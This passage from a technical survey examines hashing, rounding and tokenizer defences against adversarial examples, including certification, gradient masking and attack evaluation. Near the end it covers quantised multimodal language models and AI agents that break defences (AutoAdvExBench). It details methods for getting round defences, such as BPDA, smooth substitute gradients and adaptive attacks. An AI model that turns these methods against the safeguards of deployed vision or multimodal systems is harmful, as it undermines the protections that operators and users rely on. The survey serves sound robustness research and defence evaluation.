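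A neural network cannot simply take a property-preserving hash as input in place of LSH values either. Asghar and colleagues changed one value in each of 1,000 random images by a single level. On average, 2,004.4 of the hash's 2,007 coefficients changed, while 2,004.5 differed between unrelated images. Only Eval's comparison of two hashes reveals whether their inputs are close, so a network that receives one hash at a time has almost nothing to learn from.

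## When an input is safe inside its bucket

If every input within the perturbation budget of $x$ lies in the same bucket as $x$, a classifier that uses only the hash gives them all the same label. No attack within that budget can change the label, even if the attacker knows the hash. This condition is easy to check, but it almost never holds for images, so in practice robustness depends mostly on what the classifier does when the bucket changes.

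### The distance to the nearest border

Let $T$ be a hash after the random draw, so that its buckets no longer move. The border distance of $x$ is the distance to the nearest input in a different bucket:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\, d(x,x') : T(x') \ne T(x) \,\}.$$

If $\varepsilon < \rho(x)$, every perturbation within the budget leaves $x$ in the same bucket, so the inequality is a robustness certificate for any classifier that uses only the hash. The certificate holds even against attackers who know every detail of the hash and have unlimited computing power.

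For $m$ random hyperplanes with perpendicular vectors $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the border distance depends on how the budget measures change:

$$\rho_2(x) = \min_i \frac{|a_i \cdot x|}{\lVert a_i \rVert_2}, \qquad \rho_\infty(x) = \min_i \frac{|a_i \cdot x|}{\lVert a_i \rVert_1}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ formula divides by the sum of absolute values because many small changes add up, as in the linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

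For a grid of width $w$ with offsets $b_i$, let $u_i = (x_i + b_i) \bmod w$ be the position of coordinate $i$ inside its interval. Then

$$\rho(x) = \min_i \min(u_i,\; w - u_i).$$

This value is the same for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, because the shortest way out of a cube changes only one coordinate.

Bit sampling has no such margin, because flipping one sampled bit changes the hash. So $\rho(x) = 1$ for every input, and an attacker who can flip one bit can move the input to another bucket. The only exceptions are inputs whose sampled bits the attacker cannot change, such as malware that already has all the sampled features when the attacker can only add features.

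### How often the whole budget fits

Take a grid of width 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, which a random shift of the grid ensures for any image. One value stays in its interval under every allowed change if it is more than 8/255 from both ends. The probability of this is

$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{w} = 1 - \frac{0.0627}{0.5} \approx 0.87.$$

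A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and it is safe in its bucket only if none of them can cross a border. The probability of that is $0.8745^{3072}$, or about $10^{-179}$. On average, about 385 values are close enough to a border to cross it. The attacker can choose separately whether to move each of these across, and so can reach about $2^{385}$ buckets.

Hyperplanes do no better. In the earlier example with 64 hyperplanes and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a perturbation chosen before the hyperplanes are drawn leaves all 64 bits unchanged 71 percent of the time. But the probability that no perturbation within the budget can cross a given hyperplane is 0.36, and the probability that none can cross any of the 64 is $2 \times 10^{-29}$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the probability for a single hyperplane is only about 1 percent.

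For the whole budget to fit inside a bucket in half of all draws, the grid would need a width of about 278, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. With such a grid, only about 11 of the 3,072 values would have a border in their range, so the classifier would receive about 11 bits per image. Larger images don't help, because the number of borders that meets this target is about $\ln 2 / (2\varepsilon)$ regardless of the number of pixels.

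*Conditional Linear Regression* (2018) uses a padded decomposition, a type of random partition from clustering. It limits the diameter of each cluster and, with a stated probability, puts all points within a given radius of a point in that point's cluster. A defence needs the whole neighbourhood to stay together in this way, but LSH guarantees collisions only for one pair of points at a time.

Changing the shape of the buckets cannot remove the problem either. Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Geometry of Rounding*, proved that if every bucket in $n$-dimensional space has diameter at most $D$, some point has at least

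$$\left(1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{D}\right)^n$$

buckets within distance $\varepsilon$. With $D = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $n = 3{,}072$, this is more than $10^{157}$. They also proved a version for inputs whose values run from 0 to 1, which requires only that no bucket contain both an input with 0 at some coordinate and an input with 1 at the same coordinate. At this budget, some input then has more than $10^{27}$ buckets within reach. Both theorems concern the worst point, which need not look like a photograph. Real images could still be safe if they happened to avoid the borders.

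### Certifying a classifier behind rounding

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-studied test of this possibility. The defence it tests rounds every pixel to the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes, then passes the result to a neural network. Rounding divides the inputs into buckets with borders, as LSH does, but it is not LSH because it has no random draw and hence no collision probability. The paper's certificate still works for any hash whose reachable values a defender can list.

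For each image it proceeds as follows:

1. For each pixel $x_i$, find the nearest code $c^*$.
2. List every code $c$ with $|x_i - c| \le |x_i - c^*| + 2\varepsilon$. An attack can move the pixel at most $\varepsilon$ closer to another code and at most $\varepsilon$ further from its own, so no code outside this list can become the nearest.
3. Form every combination that takes one code from each pixel's list.
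4. Run the network on each combination. If it always gives the correct label, the image has a certificate.

When every list contains a single code, the image is safe inside its bucket and one run is enough. Otherwise, the certificate also depends on the network giving the correct label in every reachable bucket.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 10,000 MNIST digits using two codes. They gave up on an image if it had more combinations than a set limit, which was between $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) and $2^{30}$ (about a billion) depending on the budget.

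| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Certified | Some combination mislabelled | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The 96.43 percent at a budget of 0.1 was better than the 94.18 percent that the researchers cite as the best earlier certified result, which used a much more elaborate method. At 0.3, enumeration certified only 4.31 percent of the digits, but it found a wrong label for only two of the others and ran out of time on the rest, which may still be safe. When the researchers attacked an adversarially trained network behind the same two codes, it still labelled 97.24 percent correctly. Robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere between 4 and 97 percent.

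A better search can narrow such a gap. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, rounded the inputs and used a network whose weights and activations take only a few values. They expressed whether any reachable input gets a wrong label as a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, which either finds an assignment that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. For their larger network, the solver decided every MNIST digit, taking about 0.1 seconds per digit. At a budget of 0.3, 77.59 percent of the digits were provably safe. PGD had left 87.90 percent correctly labelled, so about one digit in ten had an adversarial input that PGD missed.

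Almost none of that proven safety can come from inputs staying inside their buckets. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding steps of $2\varepsilon$, and every value in an interval that wide is within $\varepsilon$ of a border. The network itself has to tolerate the changes, so they trained it on adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, the same approach proved only 22.55 percent of the photographs safe against changes of up to 8/255, and the network classified 35.00 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly.

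### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues also attacked their defence on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, using a smooth substitute for the gradient of the rounding step. The table shows percentage accuracy for different numbers of levels per colour, using networks that had not been retrained on rounded images. The attack budget was 2/255 for the naturally trained network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one.

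| Levels per colour | Natural training, clean | Natural training, attacked at 2/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 | 18.1 | 74.6 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 83.7 | 9.1 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 6.7 | 87.1 | 47.1 |
| 32 | 94.4 | 4.5 | 87.2 | 47.2 |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0 | 4.2 | 87.3 | 45.5 |

With natural training, no number of levels gives both good accuracy and useful resistance. Retraining on the rounded images helps, especially with two levels, where clean accuracy rises to 80.4 percent and accuracy under attack to 46.4 percent. But the adversarially trained network is about as accurate under attack without rounding, even though the attack budget is four times as large, and its clean accuracy is higher.

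Rounding adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. This may not be a real gain, because the researchers attacked the unrounded network with ordinary PGD and the rounded ones with substitute gradients, and a slightly weaker attack would produce the same difference.

They then tried fitting the codes to the training data. One algorithm picks the most common colour in the training images, removes all training pixels within a set distance of it, and repeats until it has enough codes. With 300 colours chosen this way, the naturally trained network scored 91.3 percent on clean images and 7.6 percent under attack. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3 and 46.9 percent. These results were little better than those from evenly spaced levels.

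### Counting the buckets within reach

Chen and colleagues explain these results by treating each bucket as an equivalence class, a set of images that are indistinguishable after rounding. If pixel $i$ can reach $|C_i|$ different codes, the number of classes within the budget of an image is

$$\prod_i |C_i|.$$

For the median MNIST digit, about 47 of the 784 pixels can change their code, which gives $2^{47}$ classes, or about 140 trillion, far above the limit at which enumeration stopped. For the median CIFAR-10 photograph with 300 codes, the number of classes is about $300^{276}$, which has more than 680 digits.

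Their argument against rounding runs as follows:

1. A naturally trained network changes its label under tiny perturbations, so the neighbourhood of almost any image is full of small regions with wrong labels.
2. To keep the network accurate, the buckets have to be small, so many of them lie within the budget.
3. With so many buckets within reach, at least one very probably gets a wrong label.

This argument is heuristic, and the number of buckets alone does not determine whether an image is safe. An image with $2^{47}$ buckets in reach is safe if the network labels all of them correctly. The argument depends on its first step, which describes naturally trained networks. Adversarial training is meant to make that step false, and the CIFAR-10 results show that it does so for many images.

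### The trade-off on a single pixel

Coarse buckets group images that need different labels, but if buckets are fine, an attacker can easily move an image out of its bucket. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with one-pixel images whose values lie between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal intervals, and the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 from one interval to the next.

Suppose there are ten intervals, all values are equally likely, and the attacker can move the pixel by 0.03. The defender spaces $k$ codes evenly and gives each bucket its most common label. Ties go to label 0.

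| Codes | Accuracy | Inputs that cannot leave their bucket | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 46% | 46% |
| 20 | 100% | 4% | 46% |

With five codes, every bucket is half label 0 and half label 1, so the classifier is no better than guessing. With ten, the bucket borders match the class borders, and values within 0.03 of one of the nine inner borders make up 54 percent of the range. With 20, almost every input can leave its bucket, but robust accuracy does not fall further because half of the new buckets' borders separate buckets with the same label, and crossing them does not change the label.

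The example also makes rounding look worse than it is, because its classes touch. Within 0.03 of a class border, the attacker can move a pixel to a value that belongs to the other class. Any classifier that labels every value correctly therefore has the same 46 percent robust accuracy, whether or not it rounds its input. The classes of real images are further apart than the attacker's budget, since changing the colours in a photograph of a frog by 8/255 doesn't turn it into a photograph of a ship.

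### Why gaps in the data help

Now suppose values occur only within 0.01 of the middle of each interval. With ten codes, every input is at least 0.04 from a border, and the attacker can move it by only 0.03. Accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100 percent.

The codes have to match the gaps between classes. In another one-pixel example from Chen and colleagues, one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 sends both classes to 1 and removes the difference between them, while codes at 0.6 and 1 keep it.

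They generalise this to images with many pixels. In their model, each pixel starts as one of several true codes that are at least $\Gamma$ apart and then receives noise of at most $\Gamma/8$. With enough training data, their algorithm finds codes within some distance $\nu < \Gamma/16$ of the true ones. An attacker with a budget of $5\nu$ can then move a pixel by less than $5\Gamma/16$. Adding up the noise, the attack and the error in the code, the pixel ends up less than

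$$\frac{2\Gamma}{16} + \frac{5\Gamma}{16} + \frac{\Gamma}{16} = \frac{\Gamma}{2}$$

from its own code. It is more than $\Gamma/2$ from all the others, so it still rounds to its own code. The network only has to tolerate the small error $\nu$ in the codes themselves, which is one-fifth of the attacker's budget.

MNIST roughly fits this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. CIFAR-10 does not fit it, because its training images contain about 4 million distinct colours with no clear gaps between them. More than 1.5 million of the training pixels lie within 8 levels, in each channel, of a single colour. Rounding pixel by pixel needs gaps between the colours of individual pixels, which is a much stronger condition than separation between the classes as whole images, which CIFAR-10 may still have.

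Later designs aim to avoid this. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) chooses a separate codebook for each image and, for a simplified model of MNIST, proves stronger guarantees than a fixed codebook gives. An attacker who changes the image may then be able to move the codes as well. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) rounds in higher-dimensional spaces instead of one pixel at a time. It builds on a method that adds random noise before rounding, so its certified accuracy does not come from bucket borders alone.

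### Coarse and fine rounding in a current vision model

The trade-off reappears in recent work on large pretrained models. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used dithering to protect DINOv2, a vision model that many systems use without retraining. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of $K$ levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which keeps average colours close to the original. The researchers attacked the model with PGD and the structure invariant attack (SIA), allowing $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 3/255. SIA averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives preprocessing. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

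| Levels $K$ | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 78.4 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 41.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 94.9 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| No dithering | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With plain rounding, about 5 percent of evenly spread values are within 3/255 of a border if there are three levels, and about 45 percent are if there are 20. Dithering complicates this count because the error carried over from one pixel can change how later ones round. Plain rounding to three levels did somewhat worse than dithering, scoring 85.9 percent on clean images and 65.7 percent under SIA.

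These attacks ignored the dithering. When the researchers adapted SIA to it, accuracy with three levels fell from 75.2 to 69.3 percent. The 69.3 percent is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The adapted attack became weaker when it quantised the image at every step, which suggests its gradients were poor.

### Buckets inside the network

A discrete image tokenizer rounds later, after an encoder network has turned the image into a list of vectors. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and the number of that entry is the token. Other models use the tokens to label images, answer questions about them or generate new ones.

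Here the border distance applies to the encoder's vectors, and a tiny change in the pixels may move a vector a long way. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor $\Lambda$, an image whose vectors have border distance $\rho$ is at least $\rho/\Lambda$ from the nearest border in pixel space. Wide buckets therefore help little when $\Lambda$ is large.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, measured how fragile such systems are. A classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok correctly labelled 99.2 percent of the images in Imagenette, a ten-class data set. An attack with a budget of 2/255 reduced this to 0.0 percent. The researchers then trained the encoder to keep its vectors stable under attack but left the codebook unchanged, so the buckets stayed the same. With the lightest version of this training, accuracy was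 99.2 percent on clean images and 92.1 percent under the same attack budget.

They also found that with another tokenizer, TiTok, attacks that failed to fool the classifier still changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. An image can therefore leave nearly all of its buckets and keep its label.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, separated crossing a border from moving far beyond it. Both of their attacks push each vector towards the nearest border, but one stops gaining once the token changes, while the other keeps pushing. They measured the damage with AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the medical tokenizer MedITok, at a budget of 2/255 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1:

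| Attack | Tokens changed | AUC of a classifier reading the codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.919 |
| Stops gaining at the border | 99.3% | 0.868 |
| Keeps pushing past the border | 98.6% | 0.239 |

The second attack moved the vectors about twice as far. The attacks probably differed in damage because neighbouring codes stand for similar features, so a small step across a border barely changes the output of a classifier that varies smoothly from code to code. But the two attacks did about the same damage, with AUCs of 0.764 and 0.769, on a tokenizer that rounds each number separately instead of using a learned codebook.

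Training the encoder also helped less in this study. Loughzali and colleagues' encoder did well against the attack it was trained on, but a different attack through the whole system brought the AUC to about 0 on the tokenizers with learned codebooks. They fine-tuned on adversarial versions of only 128 images per data set, prepared in advance, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set and computed new attacks during training. These differences in training may account for much of the difference in results.

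*Q-MLLM* (2025) adds a quantisation codebook to a language model that also reads images, and credits the codebook with "fundamentally blocking the end-to-end gradient path" that attacks rely on. Blocking this path affects how an attacker searches, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between an image and the border of its bucket. A bucket with a harmful output can still lie within the attacker's budget even when no gradient leads to it.

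## What gradient masking is and how to recognise it

A defence masks gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for an attacker to follow, a definition Athalye and colleagues quote from earlier work. The gradient may be zero, missing or pointing the wrong way, even though adversarial inputs still exist within the attacker's budget. Some networks learn to break gradient descent during training, but Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of the defence. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

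### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, either because the defence contains a step or because of numerical error.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices at test time. A gradient computed for one choice may be no use for the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. The chain rule multiplies one factor per round, so 50 factors of 0.5 shrink a gradient to about $10^{-15}$ of its size, and 50 factors of 2 enlarge it by about $10^{15}$.

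Most hashes shatter gradients. Suppose an input $x$ lies 0.3 from a random hyperplane. A move of length $t < 0.3$ in any direction $v$ leaves it on the same side, so

$$\frac{h(x + tv) - h(x)}{t} = 0 \quad \text{for } 0 < t < 0.3,$$

and the derivative is zero. On the hyperplane itself the hash jumps and has no derivative, but hyperplanes have no volume, so almost no input lies exactly on one. The same holds for the walls of a grid. PGD therefore never leaves its random starting point, and running it with 20 restarts amounts to 20 random guesses.

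Replacing the step with a steep smooth curve doesn't necessarily help. If the curve is $1/(1 + e^{-100\,a \cdot x})$ and the input is half a unit from the hyperplane, the output differs from 0 or 1 by only $2 \times 10^{-22}$. On the side where the output is close to 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the slope then gives zero.

A defender who draws a new hash for every input combines shattered gradients with randomness. Take a one-dimensional grid of width 1 with a random shift $b$, so that the hash is $\lfloor x + b \rfloor$. Every draw has slope zero almost everywhere, but the average output over all draws is $x$, which has slope 1. An attacker who averages the gradients therefore gets zero, but can recover the slope by estimating the average output from many queries.

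HashTran-DNN uses two hashes, and only the tree-based LNH shatters gradients. The other, bit sampling, does not mask gradients because it copies coordinates and passes their gradients back unchanged.

### Masking and robustness are separate properties

Gradient masking affects which adversarial inputs an attack can find, while robustness depends on whether any exist within the budget. A defence can have either property, both or neither.

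| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Masked** | MNIST digits rounded to black or white | thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 |
| **Not masked** | adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | an ordinary network |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of bits, with a 1 for each level that the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. The encoding is a piecewise-constant map, like a grid hash. The encoding's designers built a special attack for it, which left accuracy at 50 percent for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which replaces the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and reduced accuracy to 0 percent by finding adversarial inputs that the earlier attack had missed.

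Rounding the pixels of MNIST digits to black or white shatters the gradient just as thoroughly, but nearly all the digits are certified robust at a perturbation budget of 0.1, so no attack within that budget can succeed on those digits.

Adversarial training usually leaves gradients intact. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and they list that accuracy as 47 percent on CIFAR-10. But masking can still occur. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work that attributes inflated results for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to masking under certain training settings.

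### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five behaviours that suggest masking, and caution that these may not cover every case. Some of these signs are unreliable on hashed classifiers.

One sign of gradient masking is that a one-step attack beats an iterative attack. The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. This sign can be absent when masking is complete. If a hash makes the gradient exactly zero, the fast gradient sign method returns the original image and PGD returns a random point nearby, and neither does well. The sign is more likely to appear when the attacker uses a poor substitute gradient, because one large step may cross more bucket borders than many small steps that partly cancel. A badly chosen step size can also produce it without any masking.

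Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, since a white-box attacker could run the same attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this sign of gradient masking in its designers' own tests, with 80 percent accuracy under their white-box attack but 67 percent on inputs transferred from another network. The comparison is useful for a hash because any transfer attack that works at all will probably beat PGD. The sign does not appear if the black-box attack fails too. This may happen because the surrogate is too different from the target, or because a query attack takes small steps inside a bucket and gets the same score every time. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) misdirects attackers who estimate gradients from scores, so their failure would not show that the classifier is robust.

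An attack on an image classifier should always succeed if the perturbation is unlimited, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. PGD on a hashed classifier fails this test if it starts from the image itself. With an unlimited budget, a random starting point is noise, and a ten-class classifier that gives all noise the same label would be wrong on about 90 percent of a balanced test set. The attack would then appear to succeed without having used a gradient. Malware needs a different test because the attacker may only be able to add features. Herzog and colleagues' detector provably keeps flagging an app whatever the attacker adds, so the failure of an unlimited attack there doesn't indicate gradient masking.

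If random sampling finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses, this suggests that the gradients are masked. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more. This test can expose masking in a hashed classifier if the image is close to a border where the label changes. But in the earlier example with 64 hyperplanes, a random perturbation flipped far fewer bits than a chosen one of the same length. If the label changes only after 18 particular bits flip, even 100,000 random points will almost certainly fail to change it, so a random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness.

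A larger budget should also make an attack more successful. If a hash gives PGD no useful gradient, accuracy may hardly change as the budget grows. But accuracy can also stay nearly flat over a limited range because the model really is robust there. For the rounded MNIST digits, the share certified as robust falls by only one percentage point when the budget doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

### The warning signs in the HashTran-DNN results

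Li and colleagues tested three attacks, each with 10, 20 and 30 added features. Each cell lists the three accuracies in percent, in that order.

| Network | JSMA | GD-KDE | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.4, 41.7, 35.1 | 51.1, 10.9, 0.6 | 57.3, 38.7, 5.6 |
| LSH with autoencoder | 94.4, 100, 100 | 89.9, 94.6, 96.2 | 92.1, 98.6, 99.8 |
| LNH with autoencoder | 97.0, 96.8, 96.8 | 95.2, 94.6, 93.6 | 97.2, 95.6, 93.4 |
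| Adversarial training | 98.9, 99.8, 100 | 98.9, 99.6, 100 | 98.7, 99.8, 100 |

LSH with the autoencoder uses bit sampling, which leaves gradients intact. Even so, larger budgets make the attacks less successful against it, which looks like a clear sign of gradient masking. LNH does shatter gradients, but its accuracy falls slightly as the budget grows, as expected. Judging by the effect of budget alone would therefore identify the wrong hash as the one that masks gradients.

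This happens because the attacks took their gradients from an unhashed surrogate, and larger perturbations transferred less well. The autoencoder's filter probably explains part of the rise for LSH, but adversarial training shows the same rise without an autoencoder. The adversarially trained network was trained on apps with added features, so it may treat more additions of the same kind as evidence of malware.

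The other signs are hard to check, because Li and colleagues did not run white-box attacks, one-step attacks or random sampling. The mimicry attack had no limit on additions, but it also relied on the surrogate. The published results therefore do not show whether masking would protect LNH against a white-box gradient attack, or how many adversarial apps such an attack would miss.

### Indicators of attack failure

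The five signs compare attacks after they have finished. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines what happens during an attack. The last column of the table lists what its six indicators would show for ordinary PGD run on a classifier behind the 64 hyperplanes.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Behind 64 hyperplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | on almost every input |
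| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by at least 10 percent on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | rarely, because most inputs are further from a border |
| Silent success | the attack passes an adversarial input but returns a later point that is not adversarial | never, because PGD does not move |
| Incomplete optimisation | in the last 10 steps, the best loss still improves by at least 1 percent of its total range | not meaningful, because the loss stays the same |
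| Transfer failure | the result fools the surrogate but not the target | only if the attacker uses a surrogate |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a budget | if PGD starts from the input itself |

Silent success turned out to affect the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries. It makes a defence look stronger without any masking.

Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG compression rounds an image's frequency components, so it too is piecewise constant. The original evaluation generated adversarial images against the network without the compression step and then tested them on the full defence, which left accuracy at 74 percent. The transfer indicator triggered on 78 percent of the samples. Pintor and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the compression and a better loss function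 in the attack, and accuracy dropped to about 1 percent. In contrast, no indicator triggered for an undefended network with 0 percent accuracy under attack or an adversarially trained one with 48 percent.

The transfer indicator can be estimated for HashTran-DNN. When GD-KDE added up to 30 features, an undefended network with the surrogate's architecture recognised 0.6 percent of the apps, while LNH with the autoencoder recognised 93.6 percent. At least 92.9 percent of the apps therefore fooled the undefended network but not the defended one. By Pintor and colleagues' standard, this gap is a reason to build a better attack before trusting the defended network's high accuracy.

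The indicators can detect problems with an attack, but they cannot show whether the defence is robust. For example, the indicator for unavailable gradients would trigger on the rounded MNIST digits, even though most of them have certificates at a budget of 0.1. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers. When they tested six published robust image models, unconstrained attacks failed on at least 2 of 10 inputs for every model, and they concluded that those evaluations were unreliable too.

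*DRIFT* (2025) uses another check, comparing the computed gradient with the change in loss over a short step. For its own defence, the two agreed closely and the gradients had a median length of 1.67. On a hashed classifier, agreement alone would mean little, since both numbers are zero inside a bucket. With steps of 0.01 each way and the same 64 hyperplanes, only about one random direction in 70 would cross a border between buckets. The gradient's length is more useful there, because it would be zero, which is a sign of masking.

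### Planting an adversarial input

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test with a known answer. They modify the classifier so that an adversarial input must exist, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run both sets through the network, stopping before the last layer.
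3. Train a new last layer to separate the two sets. The original image belongs with the inner points, so every point at the limit is now an adversarial input.
4. Attack the modified classifier with the method used to evaluate the original defence.
5. Try a similar number of random points for comparison.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95 percent of the images. It should also do much better than random sampling, since otherwise the test is too easy. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds.

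The attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For one of the remaining two of those 11, the attack found a planted input only 4 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues discovered that the evaluation code let part of the network change during the attack. They fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, which reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

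The remaining defence used a detector, which the attack in its original evaluation had ignored. For defences with detectors, the researchers run the test twice. In the first run, the attack must find a planted input that the detector accepts, and in the second, one that it rejects. An attack that passes only one run is probably ignoring the detector. Running the test twice would also suit HashTran-DNN, whose autoencoder rejects inputs too.

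The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the evaluation aimed a working attack away from the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. In the other, the test was so easy that random sampling succeeded more than 75 percent of the time.

A hashed classifier would need a modified version of this test. If the inner points and the points at the limit share a bucket, the network receives the same hash for both, and no last layer can separate them. Zimmermann and colleagues skip such images. With 64 hyperplanes and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a random point at the limit shares the image's hash in 71 percent of draws. The tester would have to choose points across a bucket border instead. PGD would then fail to find most of them, which would correctly show that it was too weak to evaluate the defence.

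### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 signs to argue that their defences do not mask gradients. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks all five and reports that its defence passes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks, among other things, that attacks improve with more iterations. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, argues that gradients were not masked, partly because white-box attacks had a large effect while transfer attacks had almost none. This is better evidence than similar results from two weak attacks, because it shows that the gradients helped at least one attack.

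The malware defence in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) is closer to hashing because it rounds feature values to fewer levels, which makes it piecewise constant. Gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded 18.7 to 31.5 percent of the time, no more often than the gradient attacks, and the paper concludes that the robustness is genuine. This result is evidence against simple masking, but rounding can also hinder query attacks that rely on small changes in the score, so all the attacks may have missed adversarial inputs.

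By 2025, testing with AutoAttack had become an "unwritten rule", according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). AutoAttack is the set of four attacks that tightened the upper bounds for more than 50 models. Three of the attacks need gradients, so only the fourth, a random search called Square, can make real progress on a classifier behind a hyperplane or grid hash. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square does better than the other three, but Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss problems because black-box attacks have a harder task.

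*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how close they come to an optimal result. This helps researchers avoid poor attack code, but even a well-ranked attack needs a usable gradient. *Auto-ART* calls gradient masking "still evolving" and finds no single test procedure that covers all types of system. Similarly, in privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that some defences against reconstructing training images seemed to work because researchers had tested them with fixed attacks.

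### AI agents that test defences

An adaptive attack takes skilled work, which is one reason many defences never face one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original level within the budget.

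The researchers split the task into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model in the first version of the study, and the table shows for how many of the 51 research defences it completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack | 11 |

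When the agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a component with no straightforward smooth version. Sometimes the agent produced a useless gradient, and in one case it replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels. Some iterative attacks also failed because of obfuscated gradients, and the agent never found the right fix. A classifier behind a hyperplane or grid hash would present the same difficulties.

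The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the research defences and 79 percent of the simplified ones, while a combination of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. These scores probably understate what current models can do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" over earlier models at developing software exploits, a related but different task.

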